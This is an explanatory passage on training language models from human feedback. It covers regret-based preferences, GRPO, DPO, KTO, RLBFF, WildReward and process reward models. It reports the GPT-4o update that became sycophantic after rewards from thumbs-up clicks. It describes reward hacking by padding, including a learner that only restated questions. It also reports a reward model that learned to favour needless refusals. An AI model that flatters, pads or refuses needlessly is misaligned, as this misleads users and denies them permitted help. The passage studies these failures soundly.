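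The two systems earned different returns in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers' hypothesis about loops correctly predicted which system would do better. The system that added up the scores never ended the task if some loop of behaviour had a positive total, and always ended it if every loop had a negative total. Either behaviour was an advantage only in grids where it was the best policy.

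As in the delivery study, the remedy was to add clips that continued past the end of the task and count every step after the end as 0. In 30 larger grids, this brought the highest learned score in each state closer to 0, which is what the highest advantage should be. It greatly improved the policies of systems that added up the scores, but made no noticeable difference to systems that picked the highest score.

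Knox and colleagues recommend picking the action with the highest learned advantage. Adding a constant to every action doesn't change which one is highest, so the problem with loops disappears. This also avoids a second stage of training, which would use computation and experience to recover a policy the learned function already contains. When they ran that second stage in 100 simulated grids, Q-learning learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. They suggest this may be why methods based on partial return work well even though they describe people poorly.

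But their recommendation depends on the regret model being right. If people judge by partial return instead, g is the one-step reward, and a system that picks the action with the highest g has no basis for choosing between *forward* and *back* in s1. A system that adds up g can learn the right policy in either case, provided that the data determine the constant. A designer who is unsure how people judge therefore has a reason to keep treating g as a reward.

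### Contrastive preference learning

Picking the action with the highest advantage can itself be difficult when there are a great many actions. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this step by learning a policy directly from comparisons. It uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy earns a bonus for randomness, with a weight of α. If the advantage takes this bonus into account, the optimal policy satisfies

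A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the advantages in the regret model. Without discounting, the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(Σ α log π(a|s) over the preferred clip − Σ α log π(a|s) over the other clip)

Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other clip. It needs neither a reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm.

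Suppose 71% of people prefer *forward* to *back* in one-step clips from s1, and let p be the policy's probability of going forward. With α = 1, the expression inside the loss simplifies to σ(log p − log(1 − p)), which equals p. The loss is smallest when p = 0.71, so the policy copies the split in people's choices. With α = 0.1, the loss for the same choices is smallest when p is more than 0.999. A designer who sets α too high will therefore get a policy that often goes back, the mistake most people rejected.

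The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so training cannot raise the advantages of all the actions in a state by the same constant. This removes the cause of the false preference for ending or not ending a task. But the method relies on the regret model throughout. If people judged these one-step clips by partial return, half would choose *forward* and half *back*, and the policy would learn to choose between them at random.

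### How far does the evidence for regret go?

The human evidence in the 2022 study comes from 50 people and a single map, and most of the clips were only three moves long. The participants learned the rules beforehand, and the researchers excluded those who misunderstood them. No move involved chance, so the study could not test whether people favour a good decision with an unlucky outcome over a bad decision with a lucky one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

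The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best action when they see it. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the optimal policy, and assume instead that people can predict how the policy they are watching would continue. In their model, a clip's score is its discounted reward before the last step plus the discounted action value of the last step under that policy. The model allows for some error in the person's forecast.

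For one-step clips from the same state, this amounts to comparing advantages over the current policy, which are COACH's training target. With the random learner in the corridor, *forward* from s1 is worth 7.12 and *back* 5.83, so the model predicts that 78% of people will prefer *forward*. But if the learner always steps back, both actions are worth 0 and the prediction falls to 50%. A person who knows where the goal is would presumably still prefer *forward*, even if the learner will step back on its next move.

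The model that Assmus and colleagues propose also doesn't correct for where a clip starts. The weight of −0.53 in the delivery study is about halfway between their assumption of 0 and the regret model's −1, so it doesn't clearly favour either. In 2022, Knox and colleagues had tried a related model that added the optimal value of the last state to the partial return and ignored the first state. With the human comparisons, it never led to better results than the regret model.

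Assmus and colleagues used no human judges in their experiments, so the results provide no evidence about how people choose. In the robot tasks, a program chose between clips according to the proposed model, and in a language-model task, the preferred sentence was the one a toxicity detector rated less toxic. The experiments are more informative about clip length. With longer clips, a judge sees more of the reward and has to forecast less, but makes fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. With γ = 0.99, even a 50-step clip leaves 61% of the forecast error in the score. For a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the total amount of behaviour the judge could watch, as the theory predicts.

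Partial return is also easier to compute. It is a sum of rewards, whereas regret depends on the optimal policy, which changes whenever training changes the reward function. In the delivery study, Knox and colleagues approximated the optimal values from 70 policies prepared in advance. This was feasible on a small grid with known rules and a reward function of six numbers, but even there the loss fluctuated during training. They regard more complex tasks as an open challenge.

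Wrongly assuming partial return may also do less harm than wrongly assuming regret. In simulations on 100 grids, Knox and colleagues trained each model on choices generated by the other. Learning with partial return from regret-based choices worked better than learning with regret from choices based on partial return. They do not find this worrying, because people did not seem to judge by partial return. But people did not follow the regret model exactly either, and the simulations suggest that learning with regret is more sensitive to such mismatches.

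Researchers can also avoid the choice by asking about complete runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs by their total reward when simulating people's preferences, and cites the 2022 findings as a reason not to simulate choices between short clips from summed rewards. However, a preference between two long runs gives little indication of which actions made one better.

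## What does a rating of a whole answer train a language model to do?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a person usually rates the whole answer at once. Rating the whole answer removes most of the differences between the training targets that cause trouble for robots, but it doesn't settle what the rating should measure.

### One prompt, one answer, one rating

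We can treat the prompt x as the state and the complete answer y as a single action that ends the episode. The return is then the reward R(x,y), and the second term in the formula for the action value is zero. Q(x,y) therefore equals R(x,y) under every policy, including the optimal one. The state value V(x) is the average reward of the answers the model gives to that prompt, and the advantage is R(x,y) − V(x).

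Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a prompt, so that V(x) = 5.5 and V*(x) = 8:

| Answer | Probability | Reward, return and Q | Advantage over the current policy | Optimal advantage A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 8 | +2.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | +0.5 | −2 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | −2.5 | −5 |

The last three columns differ only by a constant, so the gaps between answers are the same in each. The algorithm learns which answer is better and by how much, whichever of these quantities a rater reports. A policy label differs because it leaves out the size of the gaps.

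Each episode contains only one score, so an agent can no longer collect more by pacing back and forth. It also no longer matters whether preferences are modeled by return or by regret, because two answers to the same prompt start in the same state and run to the end. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that the two models are equivalent for text generation.

All this assumes that nothing after the answer matters. If the user asks another question or acts on the advice, R and Q can differ again.

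### A constant for each prompt

If a reward model adds some number f(x) to its score for every answer to prompt x, the number cancels in a comparison:

σ((r₁ + f(x)) − (r₂ + f(x))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Therefore, no amount of comparison data can determine f(x). *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that reward functions that differ only in f(x) also have the same optimal policy. Not knowing f(x) therefore does no harm if the reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt.

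A reward model trained to compare answers to the same prompt may give scores that are not comparable across prompts. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 9 and 7, and two answers to a hard question deserve 4 and 2. The model could fit both comparisons perfectly by scoring the better answer in each pair +1 and the worse one −1, but it would then rate the 4 above the 7. A company that blocked every answer scoring below 0 would block the 7 and allow the 4. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

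Scores from 0 to 10 would supply the missing constant. Binary labels would too, because people would mostly call both answers to the easy question good and both answers to the hard one bad. But both kinds of rating work only if raters apply the same standard to every prompt. If they mark hard questions leniently, the constant will include that leniency.

### Group-relative scores

Absolute scores lose this extra information again in the most common kind of policy training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as an estimate of V(x). Each answer's training score is

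(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and the algorithm applies it to every token of the answer. The rewards often come from an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, but a person's binary labels would work the same way. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The correct answer gets 0.875 / 0.33 = 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.33 = −0.38.

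| Correct answers out of eight | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

**A correct answer has the same label in every row, but its training score shrinks as the model improves.** COACH relied on the trainer to give less praise as the learner improved, so the trainer had to judge the learner's current policy. GRPO measures the policy by sampling from it, so a rater can supply fixed labels and the algorithm turns them into relative scores.

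Subtracting the mean rating also removes the constant shared by all ratings for a prompt. If four answers are rated 9 and four are rated 7, their training scores are +1 and −1. The training scores are the same if the ratings are 4 and 2.

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. If each answer is correct with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which earlier researchers had recorded a small Llama model's success rate. They calculated that in 44% of groups of eight, the answers would be all correct or all wrong. Another algorithm, DAPO, discards such groups and samples more.

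### The objection to dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean does not change the average direction of learning. It gives the same advantages as subtracting the average of the *other* answers' rewards, except that all are multiplied by (G − 1)/G for a group of size G. Subtracting that average, like subtracting v(s) in COACH, leaves the average direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation does change it, because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses the reward minus the mean.

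With very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p, the model's success rate on a question, whereas GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. GRPO therefore gives more than twice as much weight to a small improvement on a very hard or very easy question as to an equal improvement on one the model gets right half the time.

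It is easy to overstate what this means for a single update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes a group split seven to one as dominating the contested groups. The individual scores fit that description, since 2.65 is larger than 1. But a lopsided group has only one such score. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's whole update for a prompt equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average directions that favour the correct and the wrong answers. If that difference is equally large for both groups, the strengths of the updates are:

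| Group of eight | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Four correct | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The lopsided group moves the model less than the even one in both columns. The division raises its relative strength from 44% to 66%.

Whether that is desirable depends on the aim. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 "prompts" that each consisted of a single success probability, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may come from step size, because leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes every update smaller. In favour of leaving it out, Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance while making a small model's wrong answers much shorter. However, they had also stopped dividing each answer's loss by its length, which penalizes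 each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so the shorter answers are better evidence against dividing by length than against dividing by the standard deviation.

The same two changes together made little difference in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which trained a billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO's accuracy was 0.003 and 0.018 higher than standard GRPO's in two runs, which is about the variation between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tested removing only the division while training models to state their uncertainty accurately. This raised the average score by 0.06, and the researchers left the division out of their later experiments. *What Broke & Why* recommends dropping it when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates.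 Practice in 2026 is therefore mixed, and these results are too small to show that everyone should change.

Removing the division leaves another distortion in place. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) examines the mixed groups, those with both correct and incorrect answers, that remain after unanimous groups are dropped. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a correct answer has a true advantage of 0.95. But a mixed group of eight has a mean score of at least 0.125, so the estimate without the division can't exceed 0.875. If the model is correct 95% of the time, a correct answer has a true advantage of 0.05, but the estimate is at least 0.125. The division rescales these errors but doesn't remove them.

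### DPO: learning a policy from comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling of new answers. It starts from a standard objective for language models, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The policy that does this best is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

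β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = R(x,y) − β log Z(x)

The left side needs only the two models' probabilities. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in a comparison, which is what makes the method possible. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it, the loss for a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ is

−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)])

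Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 3 and 2, and β = 1. Then log Z is 2.62, and the left side of the rearranged equation is +0.38 for the first answer and −0.62 for the second. Rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same two numbers. DPO therefore estimates the reward minus the highest value that the penalised objective can reach for the prompt, which is a kind of optimal advantage. Unlike A*, it can be positive, because the penalised model keeps giving both answers.

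The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. With β = 1, terms of +1 and −1 give the same loss as −1 and −3, but in the second case the preferred answer's probability has fallen to 37% of its original value. The lost probability may have moved to answers that nobody compared.

DPO also treats the split in people's choices as a measure of how much better one answer is. If 73% of people prefer one of two answers, the fitted difference in reward is 1. Suppose the reference model gives the popular answer 10% of the time and the other answer 90% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal DPO policy raises the popular answer to 23%, so the model still mostly gives the less popular one. With β = 0.1, it gives the popular answer more than 99.9% of the time.

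### KTO: learning a policy from binary labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a policy on single answers that carry a label of "desirable" or "undesirable". The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory says that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. For each answer, KTO calculates

r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

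and compares it with a reference point z₀, the average of r over the answers the current model gives. The value of an answer is then

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable

λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

and *Step-KTO* (2025) writes the loss as λ_D or λ_U minus that value. The designer can use the two λ weights to balance the labels when one kind is rare. Training raises r above the reference point for good answers and lowers it for bad ones.

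These formulas show what KTO estimates when raters disagree. Suppose a share q of people call an answer desirable and the two weights are equal at 1. With s = σ(β(r − z₀)), the expected value is

q s + (1 − q)(1 − s)

This keeps rising with s if q is above one half, and keeps falling if q is below one half. So with the reference point held fixed, training pushes an answer that 51% of raters like in the same direction as one that 99% like. Cross-entropy would instead settle at s = q. KTO trains the policy toward something close to the majority vote on each answer, though in practice training ends before the probabilities reach their limits.

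The two losses also respond differently to a surprising label. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression that damps some examples. If someone labels an answer desirable when s is only 0.02, the cross-entropy update has strength 1 − s = 0.98, while KTO's has strength s(1 − s), or about 0.02, before multiplying by β. This damping limits the effect of a mistaken label, but the model also learns little from a good answer that earlier training has made much less likely than it was under the reference model.

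Unlike DPO, KTO can use the information that both answers to a prompt are bad. It lowers the probability of both, which leaves more probability for other answers. But it can't store the prompt's constant, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO matched or outperformed DPO, even though they had made its labels by splitting each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable answer. These labels still depend on which answer won the comparison, so this result alone doesn't show that people's independent labels would work. The researchers also report that KTO's success doesn't depend on data from comparisons, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

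### From scores and comparisons to named principles

A reward model can learn from numerical ratings, using regression, or from comparisons between answers. Researchers long could not tell which was better, because most datasets contained only one kind of judgement. In 2024, a team at NVIDIA created HelpSteer2-Preference by adding comparisons between answers that already had ratings, and the team's best reward model learned from both.

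Wang and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, suspected that an overall judgement of either kind hides too much about the rater's reasons. One person may reward an answer for being correct and another for being funny. Their method, RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), therefore splits judgements into yes-or-no questions about named principles, such as "Is the information accurate?" or "Is the code readable?". They preferred two options to a five-point scale because raters differ over what separates a 3 from a 4.

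The researchers used people's written comments instead of asking them these questions directly. They began with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three comments on each answer. A language model extracted principles from the comments, decided whether the answer satisfied them, and cited a supporting passage. The researchers removed the 13.8% of principles that an answer satisfied only partially. They also required similar principles to appear in the comments of all the annotators, which cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and the majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of them.

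The resulting reward model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". If "yes" has a probability of 90% and "no" has 10%, the reward is 2.2. At 99% and 1%, it is 4.6. The reward measures the model's confidence that the answer satisfies the principle, not how fully the answer satisfies it.

Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of paired answers where random guessing would get half the pairs right. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style:

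| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The HelpSteer2-Preference model | 92.5% | 43.1% | 70.7% | 66.9% |
| Trained on comparisons | 89.2% | 64.2% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Trained on yes or no for one principle | 85.3% | 72.2% | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on yes or no for many principles | 85.5% | 80.5% | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| The same model, always tested on accuracy of information | 85.3% | 79.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% |

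The second, third and fourth models learned from similar data. Replacing comparisons with a single binary question added 1.4 points on RM-Bench, and adding principles added 3.7 more, so most of the benefit came from specifying what was being judged. On JudgeBench, the model with many principles led the comparison model by 7.4 points when the researchers chose a suitable principle for each category of test, but by only 2 when they used one principle throughout, so much of the lead depends on someone knowing which principle to choose.

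Wang and colleagues then used GRPO to train a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general assistance, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the principle-based reward, and to 47.5 with the comparison-based one. The principle-based reward model also reasoned at length before answering, while the other did not, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the form of the feedback. GRPO also subtracts each group's mean reward, so the training did not depend on rewards being comparable across prompts.

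### Grades inferred from replies

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses no requested ratings. It infers a grade for each answer from what the user wrote next in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 user replies, 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

A language model sorted the replies into five classes: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. "Positive engagement" includes a follow-up question on the same topic, which might show interest or that the answer was unclear. Discarding the neutral replies left about 186,000 examples with grades from 1 to 4. The reward model, WildReward, learns to predict the probabilities that a grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. For example, probabilities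 of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. The loss uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them, but the final score counts each step as 1.

WildReward with 8 billion parameters scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, higher than all eight comparison-trained models in the test, but it scored lower than most of them on another benchmark, RewardBench. It was also better at separating well-received answers from badly received ones across different prompts, where absolute grades should help. However, that test favoured WildReward because it used WildChat conversations and nearly the same labelling procedure as WildReward's training.

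Peng and colleagues used it to improve a Llama model. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers and ran DPO on the ones with the highest and lowest scores. As with RLBFF, policy training only compared answers to the same prompt. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6.

One correction had an outsized effect. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers relabelled 572 such complaints. When a smaller version of WildReward was trained without this correction, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where the refusal was the better answer, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where a harmless prompt deserved a helpful answer. The correction taught the reward model to give higher scores to proper refusals, and apparently also to some needless ones.

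A user who wanted the dangerous information is reporting their dissatisfaction accurately, although Peng and colleagues call these complaints noise. The complaints measure whether users got what they wanted, but the training target is whether the answer was right, so collecting more complaints would not fix the problem.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

The same distinction applies to an update of GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

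OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, it said, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

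The case is reasonable evidence that the clicks contributed to the behaviour, but it can't show how much, because OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the clicks and kept the other changes. OpenAI did not claim that the clicks alone had caused the behaviour, and it still described them as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A click soon after an answer may measure the immediate reward accurately. But an algorithm that treats the click as the return assumes that the answer has no later consequences, which is false when a person acts on its advice the next day.

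**Noisy labels slow down learning, but a mismatch between approval and benefit teaches the model the wrong thing, and more data makes this worse.** Suppose an honest answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of the users who click and a flattering one from 80%, although the honest answer does more good in the long run. With ten clicks for each, the honest answer gets more thumbs-up by chance about one time in ten. With a thousand clicks for each, this almost never happens, so the algorithm more reliably learns to flatter. If a fifth of the clicks are random, the rates become 58% and 74%. The flattering answer still gets the higher rate, so the algorithm still learns to flatter, but more slowly.

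The trial release could not easily reveal such a mismatch, because a test based largely on immediate approval will favour a model trained to get that approval. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small share of users, using clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the measured results were good. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which users can judge only after seeing what came of the answer.

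## What does a score on part of an answer measure?

A rating of a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong, so for long mathematical solutions, researchers also collect scores on individual steps and train a process reward model to predict them. An outcome reward model predicts only whether the finished answer is right. When an answer has several scored parts, the training targets differ, as they did for robots.

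A score on one step can mean that the step is correct, that the answer will probably succeed from here, or that the step made success more likely. Correctness is a kind of policy label. The chance of success is a value, because if a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected return is the probability of finishing right. The change in that chance is an advantage. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem before it writes its next step:

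| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds the key substitution | Yes | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Starts some valid but unhelpful algebra | Yes | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Makes a slip that the model usually notices later | No | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The slip is the only incorrect step, but it does less harm than the valid algebra. The last two columns rank the steps in the same order only because all four start from the same point.

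### Human labels and sampled completions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A step was neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to check. It was positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative if it failed any of those four conditions. Choosing between negative and neutral is therefore mostly a judgement of correctness, while choosing between neutral and positive is closer to estimating an advantage.

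The distinction between positive and neutral steps mattered in practice. In an early phase of the project, people labelled several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. In the main phase, people labelled complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Anyone who uses the labels still has to decide whether to count neutral steps as good, even though they may add little to the solution.

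Other projects define their labels differently. *VersaPRM* (2025) instructs annotators to rate a correct but redundant step "OK" instead of "GOOD", but a step that leads in the wrong direction can still be "GOOD" if the approach was logical. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first significant error, which could be a step that made the right solution unreachable unless the step was revised. This label is nominally for correctness, but it also includes a judgement about future success.

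Usefulness also seems harder to judge than correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared two language models' labels on the steps of a system that searches for information. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 is uncertain.

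Lightman and colleagues tested their reward model by using it to choose among finished solutions. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it selected correct answers for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds learned from the same solutions, labeled by the large step-trained model, and step labels still did better. These experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so they are good evidence that step labels help to select answers, but not that they work as rewards.

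A cheaper method replaces the human labeller with sampling. The researcher stops a solution after some step, has a model complete it many times, and counts how often the final answer is right. If six of eight completions succeed, the step gets 0.75. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) notes that these labels are percentages, whereas human labels of a step's correctness are 0 or 1. The percentage estimates the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct, so a correct step can get a low score if the model can't solve the rest of the problem.

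Sampling estimates changes much less precisely than levels. Distinguishing a chance of 0.6 from one of 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 200 completions from each point. With eight from each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, so sampling error would obscure most of the changes in the table above.

### Why padding pays

Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.5 and is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 after the first, second and third steps. If an algorithm treats these values as rewards and adds them up, the total is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.4. Two filler steps that leave the chance at 0.9 raise the total to 4.2. If the algorithm adds up the changes in the chance instead, the total is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.4, with or without the filler.

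| What the algorithm adds up | Three steps | With two filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after each step | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Change in the chance of success | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A label of 1 for each correct step | 3 | 5 |

A model that maximises the first total will therefore pad its answers, much as the corridor system paced back and forth to collect scores. It may not need to solve the problem, since five steps that leave the chance at 0.5 earn 2.5, more than the good three-step solution. Correctness labels create the same incentive if filler counts as correct. Adding up the changes in value avoids this incentive because such changes are a case of potential-based shaping.

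Adding up values can also make training unstable. Changes in value always total between −1 and 1, but the values themselves can total as much as the number of steps. As answers get longer, their totals can differ more, and those differences set the size of the updates.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of padding during training in *Rewarding Progress*. When they rewarded each step with a strong model's chance of success from that point, the learner ended up only rephrasing the question. A strong model can solve the problem just as well after a restatement as before it, so each restatement earned a high score.

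### Progress measured with a different model

Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. They had to choose which model's chance to measure. Using the learner's own would only make the update larger, because a policy gradient already multiplies each step by the learner's own advantage on average.

They therefore measured progress with a second model, the prover. If Q is the learner's action value and A_prover is the change in the prover's chance of success, the training score for a step is

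Q(s,a) + α × A_prover(s,a)

where α sets the weight of the second term. The formula credits each step with its own change only. If an algorithm also credited it with all later changes, they would add up to the final outcome minus the prover's chance before the step. That chance is only a baseline for the state, as in COACH, so the prover would again contribute nothing new. Leaving out the later changes makes the prover useful, but also removes the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping. A prover that favours the wrong steps can mislead the learner.

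A good prover must also be able to tell steps apart. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the learner try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the learner's chance is q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose one step leaves the learner with a chance of 0.1 and another with 0.3:

| Attempts K | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
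| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The contrast doubles with four attempts and nearly disappears with 32. Setlur and colleagues found results consistent with this reasoning when they tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, tries several next steps for each, and continues with the highest-scoring ones. For the smallest model, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. For the largest, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter one.

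Search with these step scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. It could also match that method's accuracy with less computation, though the paper's estimates of the reduction range from 1.5 to 10 times. In reinforcement learning with the two smaller models, the step scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both learners, even though both soon outperformed it.

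This is good evidence that a step's contribution is a more useful reward than the chance of success after it. The size of the gain is less certain in 2026, because the models date from 2024 and the test covered one kind of problem, with answers that a program can check. Scoring steps by later success has since spread. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes its use in tasks where a language model takes actions and it is hard to tell whether a single action is correct.

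### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept correctness scores and changed how the algorithm combines them. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to the worst one the lowest score in the solution, and gives the later steps 0. Suppose a process reward model scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, where the third contains a mistake:

| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Credit under PURE |
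|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, even the mistake gets positive credit. PURE uses the minimum step score instead, so adding filler can't raise the result. This rule also fits how people labelled PRM800K, where one mistake was enough to make a solution count as wrong. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives low scores much more weight than high ones.

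Researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they used the usual sum of step scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, so the model being trained produced more planning and stopped solving the problems. When they used the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps.

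| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 as reported; the five listed scores average 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

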